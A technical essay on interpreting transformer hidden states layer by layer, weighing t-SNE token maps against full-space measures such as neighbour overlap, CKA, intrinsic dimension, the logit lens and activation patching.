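The cell types in these data came from clustering, which might have favoured t-SNE, so Lause and colleagues also simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion. They are right that the elephant is a much worse map, but their figures support Chari and Pachter on individual neighbours. Only about two to four of a cell's ten nearest neighbours on a t-SNE map were among its ten nearest in the full space, though nearly all ten were of the cell's own type. If token maps behave similarly, readers can fairly safely conclude from one that "bank" lies among river words, but not that "shore" is the nearest word to it.

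The disagreement is partly about what a good map should preserve. The t-SNE and UMAP maps had much higher silhouette scores than the original data. Lause and colleagues see this as a sign that distances in the full space are too noisy to be worth reproducing, whereas Bergam and colleagues would say the maps exaggerate the clusters. Both sides agree that nobody should take measurements from the map.

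de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, reviewed the field after a seminar whose participants included Kobak and one of UMAP's inventors. They compared six methods on four data sets. t-SNE preserved the most near neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce all distances, best preserved the overall arrangement. One data set is a fairly close relative of token maps: 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into 768 numbers. t-SNE and UMAP separated topics such as mathematics and video games. PCA gave a blur, since its first two axes covered only 6.6% of the variance.

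Another of their examples uses the genes of 3,450 people. A child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one population's cluster on a t-SNE map instead of between the two. A token halfway between two meanings could likewise appear inside one meaning's cluster. If "bank" moved steadily from river words to money words over six layers, it might stay in one cluster on the map for three layers and then jump to the other, so the jump would not prove that a single layer made the change.

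The review advises against computing anything further from two-dimensional positions. InterpreT computes its curves of average t-SNE distance from such positions. De Bodt and colleagues still recommend these maps for finding hypotheses, provided researchers then test the hypotheses by other means.

### The narrow cone

Real hidden states have unusual features that invented clusters lack. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older non-Transformer model. If hidden states pointed equally in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. The vectors of all three models occupy a narrow cone in nearly every layer.

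*Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) repeated the measurement with 1,000 random words and found that GPT-2 and XLNet had far narrower cones than BERT. It also reports that BERT's cone keeps narrowing with depth, whereas Ethayarajh found it much narrower in the second-to-last layer than in the last.

What does a cone do to a t-SNE map? Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a common vector $c$ and an individual part $u_i$. The individual parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to $c$ and to one another. If $c$ has length 10, then

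$$\cos(h_i,h_j)=\frac{10^2}{10^2+1^2}=0.99,\qquad \lVert h_i-h_j\rVert=\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert=\sqrt2 .$$

The tokens are almost identical by cosine similarity, but standard t-SNE uses Euclidean distance and would produce the same map if the cone were absent. An analyst who uses cosine distance can remove such a cone by first subtracting the layer's average hidden state.

Ethayarajh corrected for the cone differently, by subtracting the average similarity of random words from each result. A similarity of 0.95 between two uses of a word would normally be high, but if the average for random words is 0.99, the two uses are less alike than random words are on average. This correction makes layers easier to compare, but it does not change the order of a token's neighbours within a layer, because it subtracts the same number from every similarity.

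Later work suggests that a few coordinates can produce much of this uneven geometry. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance there. Models without such values needed hundreds of components at every depth.

### Extreme coordinates and extreme tokens

An outlier dimension is a coordinate with unusually large values across many tokens. A massive activation is an even larger value that occurs only at a particular token, usually the first. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two, though both can distort distances between hidden states. Researchers first studied large values closely when they tried to store models in 8-bit numbers. According to *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*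 (2026), large OPT and BLOOM models lost accuracy unless a few extreme dimensions kept their full precision.

The largest values differ widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports a maximum of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the values in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model grew gradually with depth and reached only 30 to 40 in the last layers. These are values of single coordinates, so a vector containing a value of 8,000 is at least that long. The growth in length that Song and Zhong measured in GPT-2 is shared across tokens, so it cancels out of a single layer's map. An extreme value at one token does not cancel out, because it changes only that token's distances.

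*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) followed the extreme token in Qwen3-4B and found that its vector kept nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers and across different tasks and inputs. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so the extreme vector can belong to an ordinary word at the start of a text. On a t-SNE map of many texts, "bank" as the first word of one text would then probably lie in a tight clump with other first words, far from its other occurrences. If "bank" were the second word, it might lie near those other occurrences.

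The usual remedy is to leave out the first token, as the study in ICLR Blogposts does, but this may not be enough for models that also process sound or images. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* cites work that found massive activations at intermediate tokens too. Listing the longest vectors in each layer would reveal them.

Extreme tokens also interfere with the usual preparation of the data. If an analyst keeps just enough principal components to cover 90% of the variance, that may be only one or two, and t-SNE would receive almost no information about how the ordinary tokens differ. Keeping a fixed number of components, such as 30, is safer. Initializing t-SNE with PCA also works less well, since the first axis would mostly separate the extreme token from the rest.

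Whether such values appear may depend on how a model is trained. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the answer, but the start-token outlier reappeared inside it. Pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier stronger. However, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a model of 1.4 billion parameters that Park and colleagues trained with a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). That model lacked the usual outliers. An analyst therefore has to check each model for outliers instead of assuming they are there.

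### Position and word frequency

Two tokens can also be close because of their positions in the text. Song and Zhong found that position has a large effect in GPT-2 and a small one in Llama 2. For BERT, *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) describes a 2020 study of the last layer, which found that a word's vector encodes the position of its sentence and that this distorts similarities between words. It attributes the effect to a training task in which BERT judged whether one sentence follows another. Two unrelated words might therefore be neighbours because both come from the second sentence.

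There is less evidence on word frequency. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* cites a paper whose title states that frequency drives outlier dimensions. Ethayarajh found that in every layer, the hidden states of very common words such as "the", "of" and "to" vary more between contexts than those of most words. He attributed this to the variety of contexts rather than to multiple meanings. Two occurrences of "of" may therefore have quite different neighbours on a map. Colouring the points by position and then by word frequency is a quick way to check whether either accounts for a cluster.

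### Three distances and three nearest neighbours

The choice of distance can change a token's neighbours before t-SNE begins. Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, and the first is an outlier dimension. Across the pool, the first coordinate has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, and the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The tracked token, "bank", is at (10, 2). The smallest distance in each column is in bold.

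| Token | Hidden state | Euclidean | Cosine | Cosine after subtracting the average | Euclidean after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (10, 4) | **2.0** | 0.017 | **0.00** | 1.0 |
| loan | (15, 2) | 5.0 | 0.002 | 0.63 | **0.5** |
| money | (20, 4) | 10.2 | **0.000** | 0.63 | 1.4 |

Under cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), the nearest word to "bank" is "money", which points in exactly the same direction. Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which shrinks differences in the outlier dimension and makes "loan" the nearest. All of these calculations are correct, and no improvement to t-SNE would make them agree.

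Standardising has its own weakness when the large value belongs to a single token. If one token in 1,000 has the value 8,000 in a coordinate and the others differ by about 1, the standard deviation is about 250. Standardising then shrinks a difference of 1 between two ordinary tokens to 0.004, so the coordinate contributes almost nothing to the distance between them.

In an example in the documentation of openTSNE, a Python version of t-SNE, points of the same class lay on opposite sides of the standard map. Cosine distance alone did not fix this. Starting from PCA brought the points closer together, and combining it with cosine distance worked best. GPT-2's design also gives a reason to use cosine distance. Each stage receives a normalised copy of the hidden state, so a difference in length alone probably has little effect, though the learned scale in the normalisation still weights some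 coordinates more than others. Running the analysis with both distances is better than relying on this argument.

### A stability check for one token

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 tokens and wants to know whether "bank" really changes neighbours between layers 5 and 6. A reasonable check has four steps:

1. Fix the pool, the distance and the preparation of the data for all layers.
2. For each layer, run t-SNE from five random starts at each of three perplexities, such as 10, 20 and 50. That makes 15 maps.
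3. On every map, list the ten tokens nearest to "bank", and calculate the share of maps on which each token appears in the list.
4. Repeat everything with the same architecture and the same texts but random, untrained weights.

The share for token $j$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$s_\ell(j)=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{r=1}^{15}\mathbf 1\big[\,j \text{ is among the ten nearest to "bank" on map } r\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If neighbours were random, a token would appear on about 0.5% of the maps. The results might look like this:

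| Neighbour of "bank" | Layer 5, trained | Layer 6, trained | Layer 5, untrained | Layer 6, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 14 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| loan | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| "bank" in another text | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| a comma | 6 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

Here the move from "river" to "loan" persists across seeds and perplexities but depends on training. The other "bank" is a stable neighbour even without training, probably because both occurrences start from the same token vector and the residual stream carries it through the layers. The comma appears only with some settings, so its presence on any one map means little.

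The starts have to be random, since runs with a PCA start would agree mainly because they begin from the same layout. The researcher should also look at each perplexity separately, because a neighbour that appears at 50 but never at 10 may reflect broader structure rather than an error. Even if two tokens are neighbours in all 15 runs at one perplexity, they may not be close in the full space, since those runs use the same affinities and can repeat the same distortion.

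Trying several perplexities and reporting the range is established practice, and both Wattenberg and colleagues and de Bodt and colleagues recommend it. Kobak and Linderman's experiment is a precedent for measuring how well a layout recurs, and Jawahar and colleagues used an untrained BERT as a control for their probes. The recurrence share for a single token, the untrained control for its map neighbours, and the figures of 15 maps and ten neighbours are proposals. No study has established what share counts as stable, so a researcher should choose a threshold before looking at the maps.

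## Measurements and interventions in the full space

Even if "river" appears next to "bank" on all 15 maps of a stability check, their hidden states may be far apart. Researchers can check this with calculations on the hidden states themselves, which take a few lines of code. These calculations also miss things, though not the same things t-SNE misses. Neither a map nor a measurement shows that the model uses a pattern. To test that, a researcher has to change a hidden state and see what effect it has.

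### How much a token changes between layers

The simplest measure compares a token with itself, using the cosine of the angle between its hidden states in adjacent layers:

$$\cos(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})=\frac{h_\ell\cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+1}\rVert}.$$

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, calculated this cosine for the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream twice per layer, before attention and before the feed-forward network, to separate the effects of the two. The cosine rose with depth, and attention changed the vectors less than the feed-forward network did. But the length of each step, $\lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\rVert$, also grew, most steeply in the last third of the model.

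A later layer can move a hidden state farther but turn it less, because hidden states get longer through the layers. Suppose an early hidden state of length 1 receives a perpendicular addition of length 0.5, and a late one of length 20 receives a perpendicular addition of length 4. The late addition is eight times as long, but the cosine between the states before and after it is 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the early one. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* classes layers with a cosine above 0.95 as idle. This goes too far, because even a small turn can change the predicted word.

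The rising cosine also seems to contradict Singh and Mueller's finding that t-SNE paths through GPT-2 turn sharply at the last layer. But Fernando and Guitchounts made their last recording before the final feed-forward network, so they would have missed a turn there.

### One word in many contexts

Within a layer, Ethayarajh measured how similar the hidden states of one word are across $n$ different contexts:

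$$\mathrm{SelfSim}_\ell(w)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\cos\!\big(h_\ell^{(j)},h_\ell^{(k)}\big).$$

Suppose three occurrences of "bank" have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and random words have an average cosine of 0.6. Ethayarajh's correction for the narrow cone subtracts 0.6 from the average for "bank", 0.8, to give a score of 0.2. In BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, this score fell with depth, and in GPT-2's last layer it was close to zero. Maps in which the occurrences of "bank" drift apart in the upper layers would be consistent with this result.

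Two neat t-SNE clusters for two senses of "bank" would need more checking. Ethayarajh found that, on average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's hidden states, which suggests that the models don't simply choose from a short list of sense vectors.

Ethayarajh also compared each word's vector with the average vector of its sentence. In BERT, words from the same sentence grew less alike in the upper layers but remained more alike than random words. This fits van Aken and colleagues' map of a middle layer, where tokens clustered by sentence. In GPT-2, words from the same sentence were no more alike than random words. This is harder to reconcile with their GPT-2 map, where whole sentences were separated in the last layer, but that map shows only one example, while Ethayarajh averaged over 500 sentences.

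### Which neighbours stay

Neighbour overlap works in the full space just as it does on maps. If $N_k^\ell(i)$ is the set of the $k$ tokens nearest to token $i$ after layer $\ell$, the overlap between two layers is

$$O_k(i)=\frac{\lvert N_k^{\ell}(i)\cap N_k^{\ell+1}(i)\rvert}{k}.$$

If three of the five tokens nearest to "bank" stay the same, the overlap is 0.6. Two random lists of five would overlap by 0.26 on average in a sentence of 20 tokens, but by only 0.0025 in a pool of 2,000.

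The same formula can compare hidden states with a map, or with something outside the model's layers. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) uses it to compare a word's neighbours in hidden states with its neighbours in data on language models' behaviour, for values of $k$ from 5 to 200. For token tracking, the most useful comparison is between the overlap across layers in the full space and the overlap across layers on the maps. If "bank" keeps 90% of its neighbours from layer 5 to layer 6 in the full space but only 30% on the maps, most of the apparent change comes from the projection.

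Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, measured nearest neighbours and drew t-SNE maps for the same models. They trained small six-layer Transformers, with the same architecture and data, to translate, to predict the next word, or to fill in masked words as BERT does. For each of 100 words, they collected the hidden states of 1,000 occurrences and mixed in 9,000 states of words with similar input embeddings, such as "are" and "was" for "is". They measured what share of an occurrence's nearest neighbours were the same word, which would be 10% if the neighbours were random.

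This share fell from layer to layer in the next-word model, but much less in the translation model. In the masked-word model, it fell at first and then recovered near the top. An estimate of how much information each hidden state contains about its input word gave similar curves. The findings held across languages, amounts of data and random starting weights.

The t-SNE maps largely agree with these counts. Occurrences of "is", "are", "was" and "were" mix in the upper layers of the translation and next-word models and separate in the masked-word model. Another map colours occurrences of "it" by their position in the sentence, and the order is still noticeable in the translation model's last layer. Voita and colleagues' full-space measurements likewise showed that this model kept the most information about position. This agreement is probably the best argument for reading t-SNE maps layer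 by layer, because the maps give examples of a pattern that the counts establish for many words.

The study also found that as the next-word model lost information about the current word, it gained information about the next one. GPT-2 also predicts the next word, so on a map of one of its late layers, "bank" may lie beside words with similar continuations instead of words with similar meanings.

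### Clusters and whole layers

One can check whether the coloured groups on a map are as separate as they look by calculating the silhouette score from the original vectors with the same labels. If this score is much lower than the map's, as in Lause and colleagues' cell data, t-SNE exaggerated the separation. The groups may still be real, since real groups can differ in ways that add little to the distances between vectors.

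If there are no labels, a clustering algorithm has to find the groups. *Part 1*, the first post in a LessWrong series on token clusters, uses HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, chooses the number of clusters itself and can leave stray tokens unassigned. This avoids van Aken and colleagues' problem of choosing the number from the map. The post covers BERT, four sizes of GPT-2, and ALBERT, a relative of BERT that applies the same layer over and over. Tokens formed clusters in every model and on every text. Models with random weights formed them too, as a simpler measure from the same post shows:

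| Model | Share of token pairs with a cosine above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, trained | up to 0.87–0.97 |
| GPT-2 large and XL, trained | 0.01–0.16 |
| GPT-2 large, random weights | about 0.75 |
| ALBERT-base, trained, at its normal depth of 12 | about 0 |
| ALBERT-base, trained, run for many more layers | about 1 |
| ALBERT, random weights | 1 by about layer 3 |

*Part 1* concludes that the architecture pulls tokens together and that training slows this down. If so, tokens moving closer with depth does not by itself show that the model learned something, and these measurements need an untrained control, as maps do. The table may overstate the collapse, though, because the measure does not subtract the layer's average vector. Some of what looks like collapse in GPT-2 small may be Ethayarajh's narrow cone, which raises the cosines without bringing the tokens closer.

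*Part 1* also compares whole layers by centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the vectors of the same tokens in two layers, one token per row, with each column's average subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if one layer is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. In the post's tests, it stayed near 1 for several layers at a time, with sharp drops in between. Tokens mostly kept their nearest neighbours during the same stretches. This supports the general idea of phases, though it doesn't show that there are four of them or that they do what van Aken and colleagues describe.

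CKA can miss changes in a token's nearest neighbours, which matter when tracking tokens across layers. For example, two groups of four tokens might lie side by side in a plane, with their centres 20 units apart. In one layer, each group forms a rectangle 1 unit wide and 2 units high, and in the next, both rectangles are 2 units wide and 1 unit high. Every token's nearest neighbour changes, so the overlap for $k=1$ is 0. But CKA is still about 0.9975, because the large distance between the groups dominates the calculation.

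At the other extreme, if all tokens of a layer nearly coincide, CKA approaches 1 automatically and rounding errors determine which token is nearest. *Part 1* leaves such layers out of both measurements.

Voita and colleagues used another method, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, which ignores any invertible linear transformation, including uneven stretching. By this measure, each layer of the translation model changed the vectors less than the one before. The other two models showed no such steady decline. Using the same method, they found that frequent words changed more than rare ones in the translation and next-word models.

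### How many dimensions the hidden states occupy

A flat map has two dimensions. How many do the hidden states need? The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the points vary locally, which can be far smaller than the length of the vectors. A common estimate at a point $x$ uses the distances $T_1,\dots,T_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_i(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

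With two neighbours, the estimate is $1/\ln(T_2/T_1)$. This gives 2 if the second neighbour is 65% farther away than the first, and about 20 if it is 5% farther. In practice, researchers combine the estimates from many points.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports estimates that rise and then fall through the layers, peaking at about 19 to 22 in six models, whose vectors have 768 to 2,048 coordinates. The paper interprets the rise as expansion while the model takes in context, and the fall as compression towards the prediction.

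Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if no layer stretches distances by more than some fixed factor. They argue that nearly all neural networks meet this condition. But when they applied a related estimator to 10,000 prompts, the estimates rose in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The curves therefore show changes in the ratios between neighbour distances, not rises and falls in the true dimension, and they don't justify saying that the space expands.

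The estimates also tend to be too low, and the error grows with the true dimension, so hidden states with an estimate of 20 may need many more directions. Either way, a map's two dimensions are far too few to keep all the distances between near neighbours.

### Reading a hidden state through the vocabulary

A map shows which tokens are near "bank" but not what the model would predict from that hidden state. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats each layer as if it were the last:

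$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big).$$

$\mathrm{LN}$ is the model's final normalisation, and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix that gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A GPT-2 map might place "bank" beside "river" and "shore" because their vectors are similar, while the lens shows "of" as the most likely next word.

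*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 on 2,500 sentences and recorded the rank of the correct next token at every layer. The ranks settled at different depths for different parts of speech, with a gap of 5.9 layers between the easiest and the hardest. When the correct word rose in rank only in the last quarter of the layers, the model's final prediction was wrong 86.1% of the time, even with credit for near-synonyms.

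Rathi also turned these paths into an uncertainty score, which separated right predictions from wrong ones slightly better than the model's final probability did (0.815 against 0.778, where 0.5 is chance). This comparison is unfair, because the paths follow the correct next word, which nobody knows when the model is in use.

The logit lens assumes that earlier layers use the same coordinates as the last one. Rathi excludes the first nine layers of Qwen3 from the averages because the lens is unreliable there. Llama and Mistral present a further difficulty, since they have separate tables of word vectors for input and output. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, found that the input table gives more readable results in early layers and the output table in later ones. By default, their tool blends the two:

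$$W_\ell=\Big(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\Big)W_{\text{in}}+\frac{\ell}{L}\,W_{\text{out}} .$$

The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the logit lens to $A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell$ instead of $h_\ell$, where $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are trained for each layer. This correction can undo a rotation or shift between layers. But like a probe, it may pick up information that the model doesn't use at that point.

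The directions that contribute most to the distance between two hidden states may not be the ones that most affect the model's predictions. Suppose two hidden states differ by 10 units in one direction and 1 unit in another. The first direction accounts for 99% of the squared distance, so it dominates a t-SNE map. If the output matrix multiplies the first difference by 0.1 and the second by 5, the second direction accounts for 96% of the squared difference in the scores. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) found that more of the structure in the last hidden layer tended to reflect a word's part of speech after the output matrix was applied.

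Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, looked up the vocabulary tokens whose input embeddings have the highest cosine with a hidden state. Their model was a BERT fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. In one scathing review, they followed the word "ashamed":

| Layer | Closest vocabulary tokens, nearest first |
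|---|---|
| Input | ashamed, embarrassed, proud, shame, afraid |
| 6 | ashamed, shame, embarrassed, sorry, embarrassment |
| 9 | ashamed, the end-of-text marker, shame, embarrassed, bad |
| 10 | the end-of-text marker, ashamed, shame, poor, embarrassed |
| 11 | the end-of-text marker, the start-of-text marker, later, is, and |
| 12 | the end-of-text marker, 2005, courses, 1985, productive |

The word remains recognisable up to layer 9 or 10. "Bad" and "poor" also enter the list before then, perhaps because the hidden state picks up the tone of the review. A map of hidden states would not have shown these words. Conti and colleagues conclude that the layers from about the eighth onward can no longer be interpreted in terms of the input embeddings.

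Two differences between the studies may explain why this seems to conflict with Voita and colleagues, who found that a masked-word model recovered the identity of words near its top layer. Their model had to predict words, whereas a BERT sentiment classifier normally uses only the final state of the marker at the start of the text, so nothing requires its other final states to resemble any word. Voita and colleagues also compared hidden states with others from the same layer, while Conti and colleagues compared them with the input embeddings.

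In the last layer, "scenery" was the nearest vocabulary token to many of the review's words. This could happen even if their hidden states differed. If the hidden states all contain a large common vector, a token whose embedding happens to point the same way will be nearest to most of them. Subtracting the layer's average hidden state before the lookup would test this.

### Changing a hidden state

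All these methods describe where hidden states lie or what someone could read from them. A pattern they find may just be left over in the residual stream from earlier layers. For example, a multilingual model's hidden states could cluster cleanly by language at layer 20 even if no later layer used the difference.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on two similar texts, copies one hidden state from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. Take the sentences about Fred and George, one ending in "he got back" and the other in "he got up", and let $s$ be the model's score for George minus its score for Fred. The effect of the patch is

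$$R=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{up}}}{s_{\text{back}}-s_{\text{up}}} .$$

If $s$ is 4 for "got back" and −2 for "got up", and copying the state of "he" after layer 9 raises the second score to 2.5, then $R$ is 0.75. That one state would be enough to produce most of the difference between the answers, which would be much stronger evidence for InterpreT's claim about pronouns than a short distance on a map. An $R$ near zero would be less conclusive, since other tokens may carry the same information.

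Copying the whole vector shows that something in it matters, but not which part. To test a gap between two clusters on a map, the researcher can replace only the component along the line between the cluster centres in the full space and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

Brunello and colleagues' tool offers a related intervention. It removes the part of a hidden state that points towards one word and puts in another:

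$$h' = h+(h\cdot e_{\text{old}})(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}),$$

where both $e$ vectors have length 1. They asked a Mistral model to reverse the digits of 13843234, and it answered 43234381 instead of 43234831. Reading the layers through the vocabulary showed an 8 in a late feed-forward output at the position where the model wrongly produced a 3. When they inserted the vector for 8 there, the model got all eight digits right but then added an extra 3. The inserted vector clearly affected the answer, but it also disturbed what came after.

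Fernando and Guitchounts moved hidden states around on a map and followed their later course. They fitted a PCA plane to the hidden states of all layers and laid a grid over it, typically of 10 by 10 points. For each grid point $z$, they calculated a full vector,

$$x=zV^{\top}+\mu,$$

where $V$ contains the two PCA directions and $\mu$ is the average of all the hidden states. They put this vector in place of the original at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 and plotted where the following steps took it. If hidden states tend towards a particular path, the displaced ones should return to it.

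In the full paper, states displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered better, while those displaced at layer 0 often ended far from the normal path and those displaced at layer 31 did worst. But in a conference abstract on the same experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts report that states were pulled back towards the original state at layers 0 and 7 and moved elsewhere in later layers. Layer 7 is the only layer where both accounts report recovery. The failure at layer 31 means little because it is the last of the model's 32 layers, so there is almost no computation left for the state to recover.

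The method also erases most of a hidden state's content when it moves the point. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, and the formula sets everything outside the plane to an average over all layers and texts. The model's response may therefore have as much to do with the erasure as with the new position. To test for this, a control could use the same formula to put the state back at its *own* position on the plane. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such jumps may not reflect how the model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping states between texts. In the abstract, they call the result preliminary, which seems right.

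### A Transformer with two-dimensional vectors

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, avoided projection by training a Transformer whose vectors have only two coordinates. Its vocabulary consists of the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign, and after each plus sign the model must output the most recent even number. The model has one layer and one attention head (a single set of attention weights) and takes in eight tokens at a time. It learned the rule almost perfectly.

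In the picture of the learned embeddings, the even numbers are spread out at the top, the odd numbers are crowded together in the centre, and the plus sign is far from both. The odd numbers are close together probably because the task never requires the model to tell them apart. The distances are exact because no projection is involved, but neighbouring numbers still don't necessarily have anything useful in common.

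The positions alone don't explain how the model finds the right number. Attention multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query and a key. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more strongly the first token attends to the second. Mahajne and Moldwin plotted the queries and keys separately. A plus sign's query matches the keys of even numbers best, especially that of the most recent one. Attention then adds a vector based on that number to the plus sign's vector. In the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, this moves the first plus sign into the region where the model predicts 4, and the last one into the region for 6.

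Those regions come from running the rest of the model on every point in the plane, so the picture also shows the effect of moving a vector. If someone moved the last plus sign's vector into the region for 8, the model would predict 8. A t-SNE map of BERT or GPT-2 can't have such a background, because each point on the map could stand for many hidden states with different predictions.

Mahajne and Moldwin analysed one trained model, and a model trained from another random start might arrange the numbers differently. They expect two coordinates to be too few for more complex rules. Because their model has only one layer, it doesn't show how later layers build on earlier movements, which a series of layer maps is meant to reveal.
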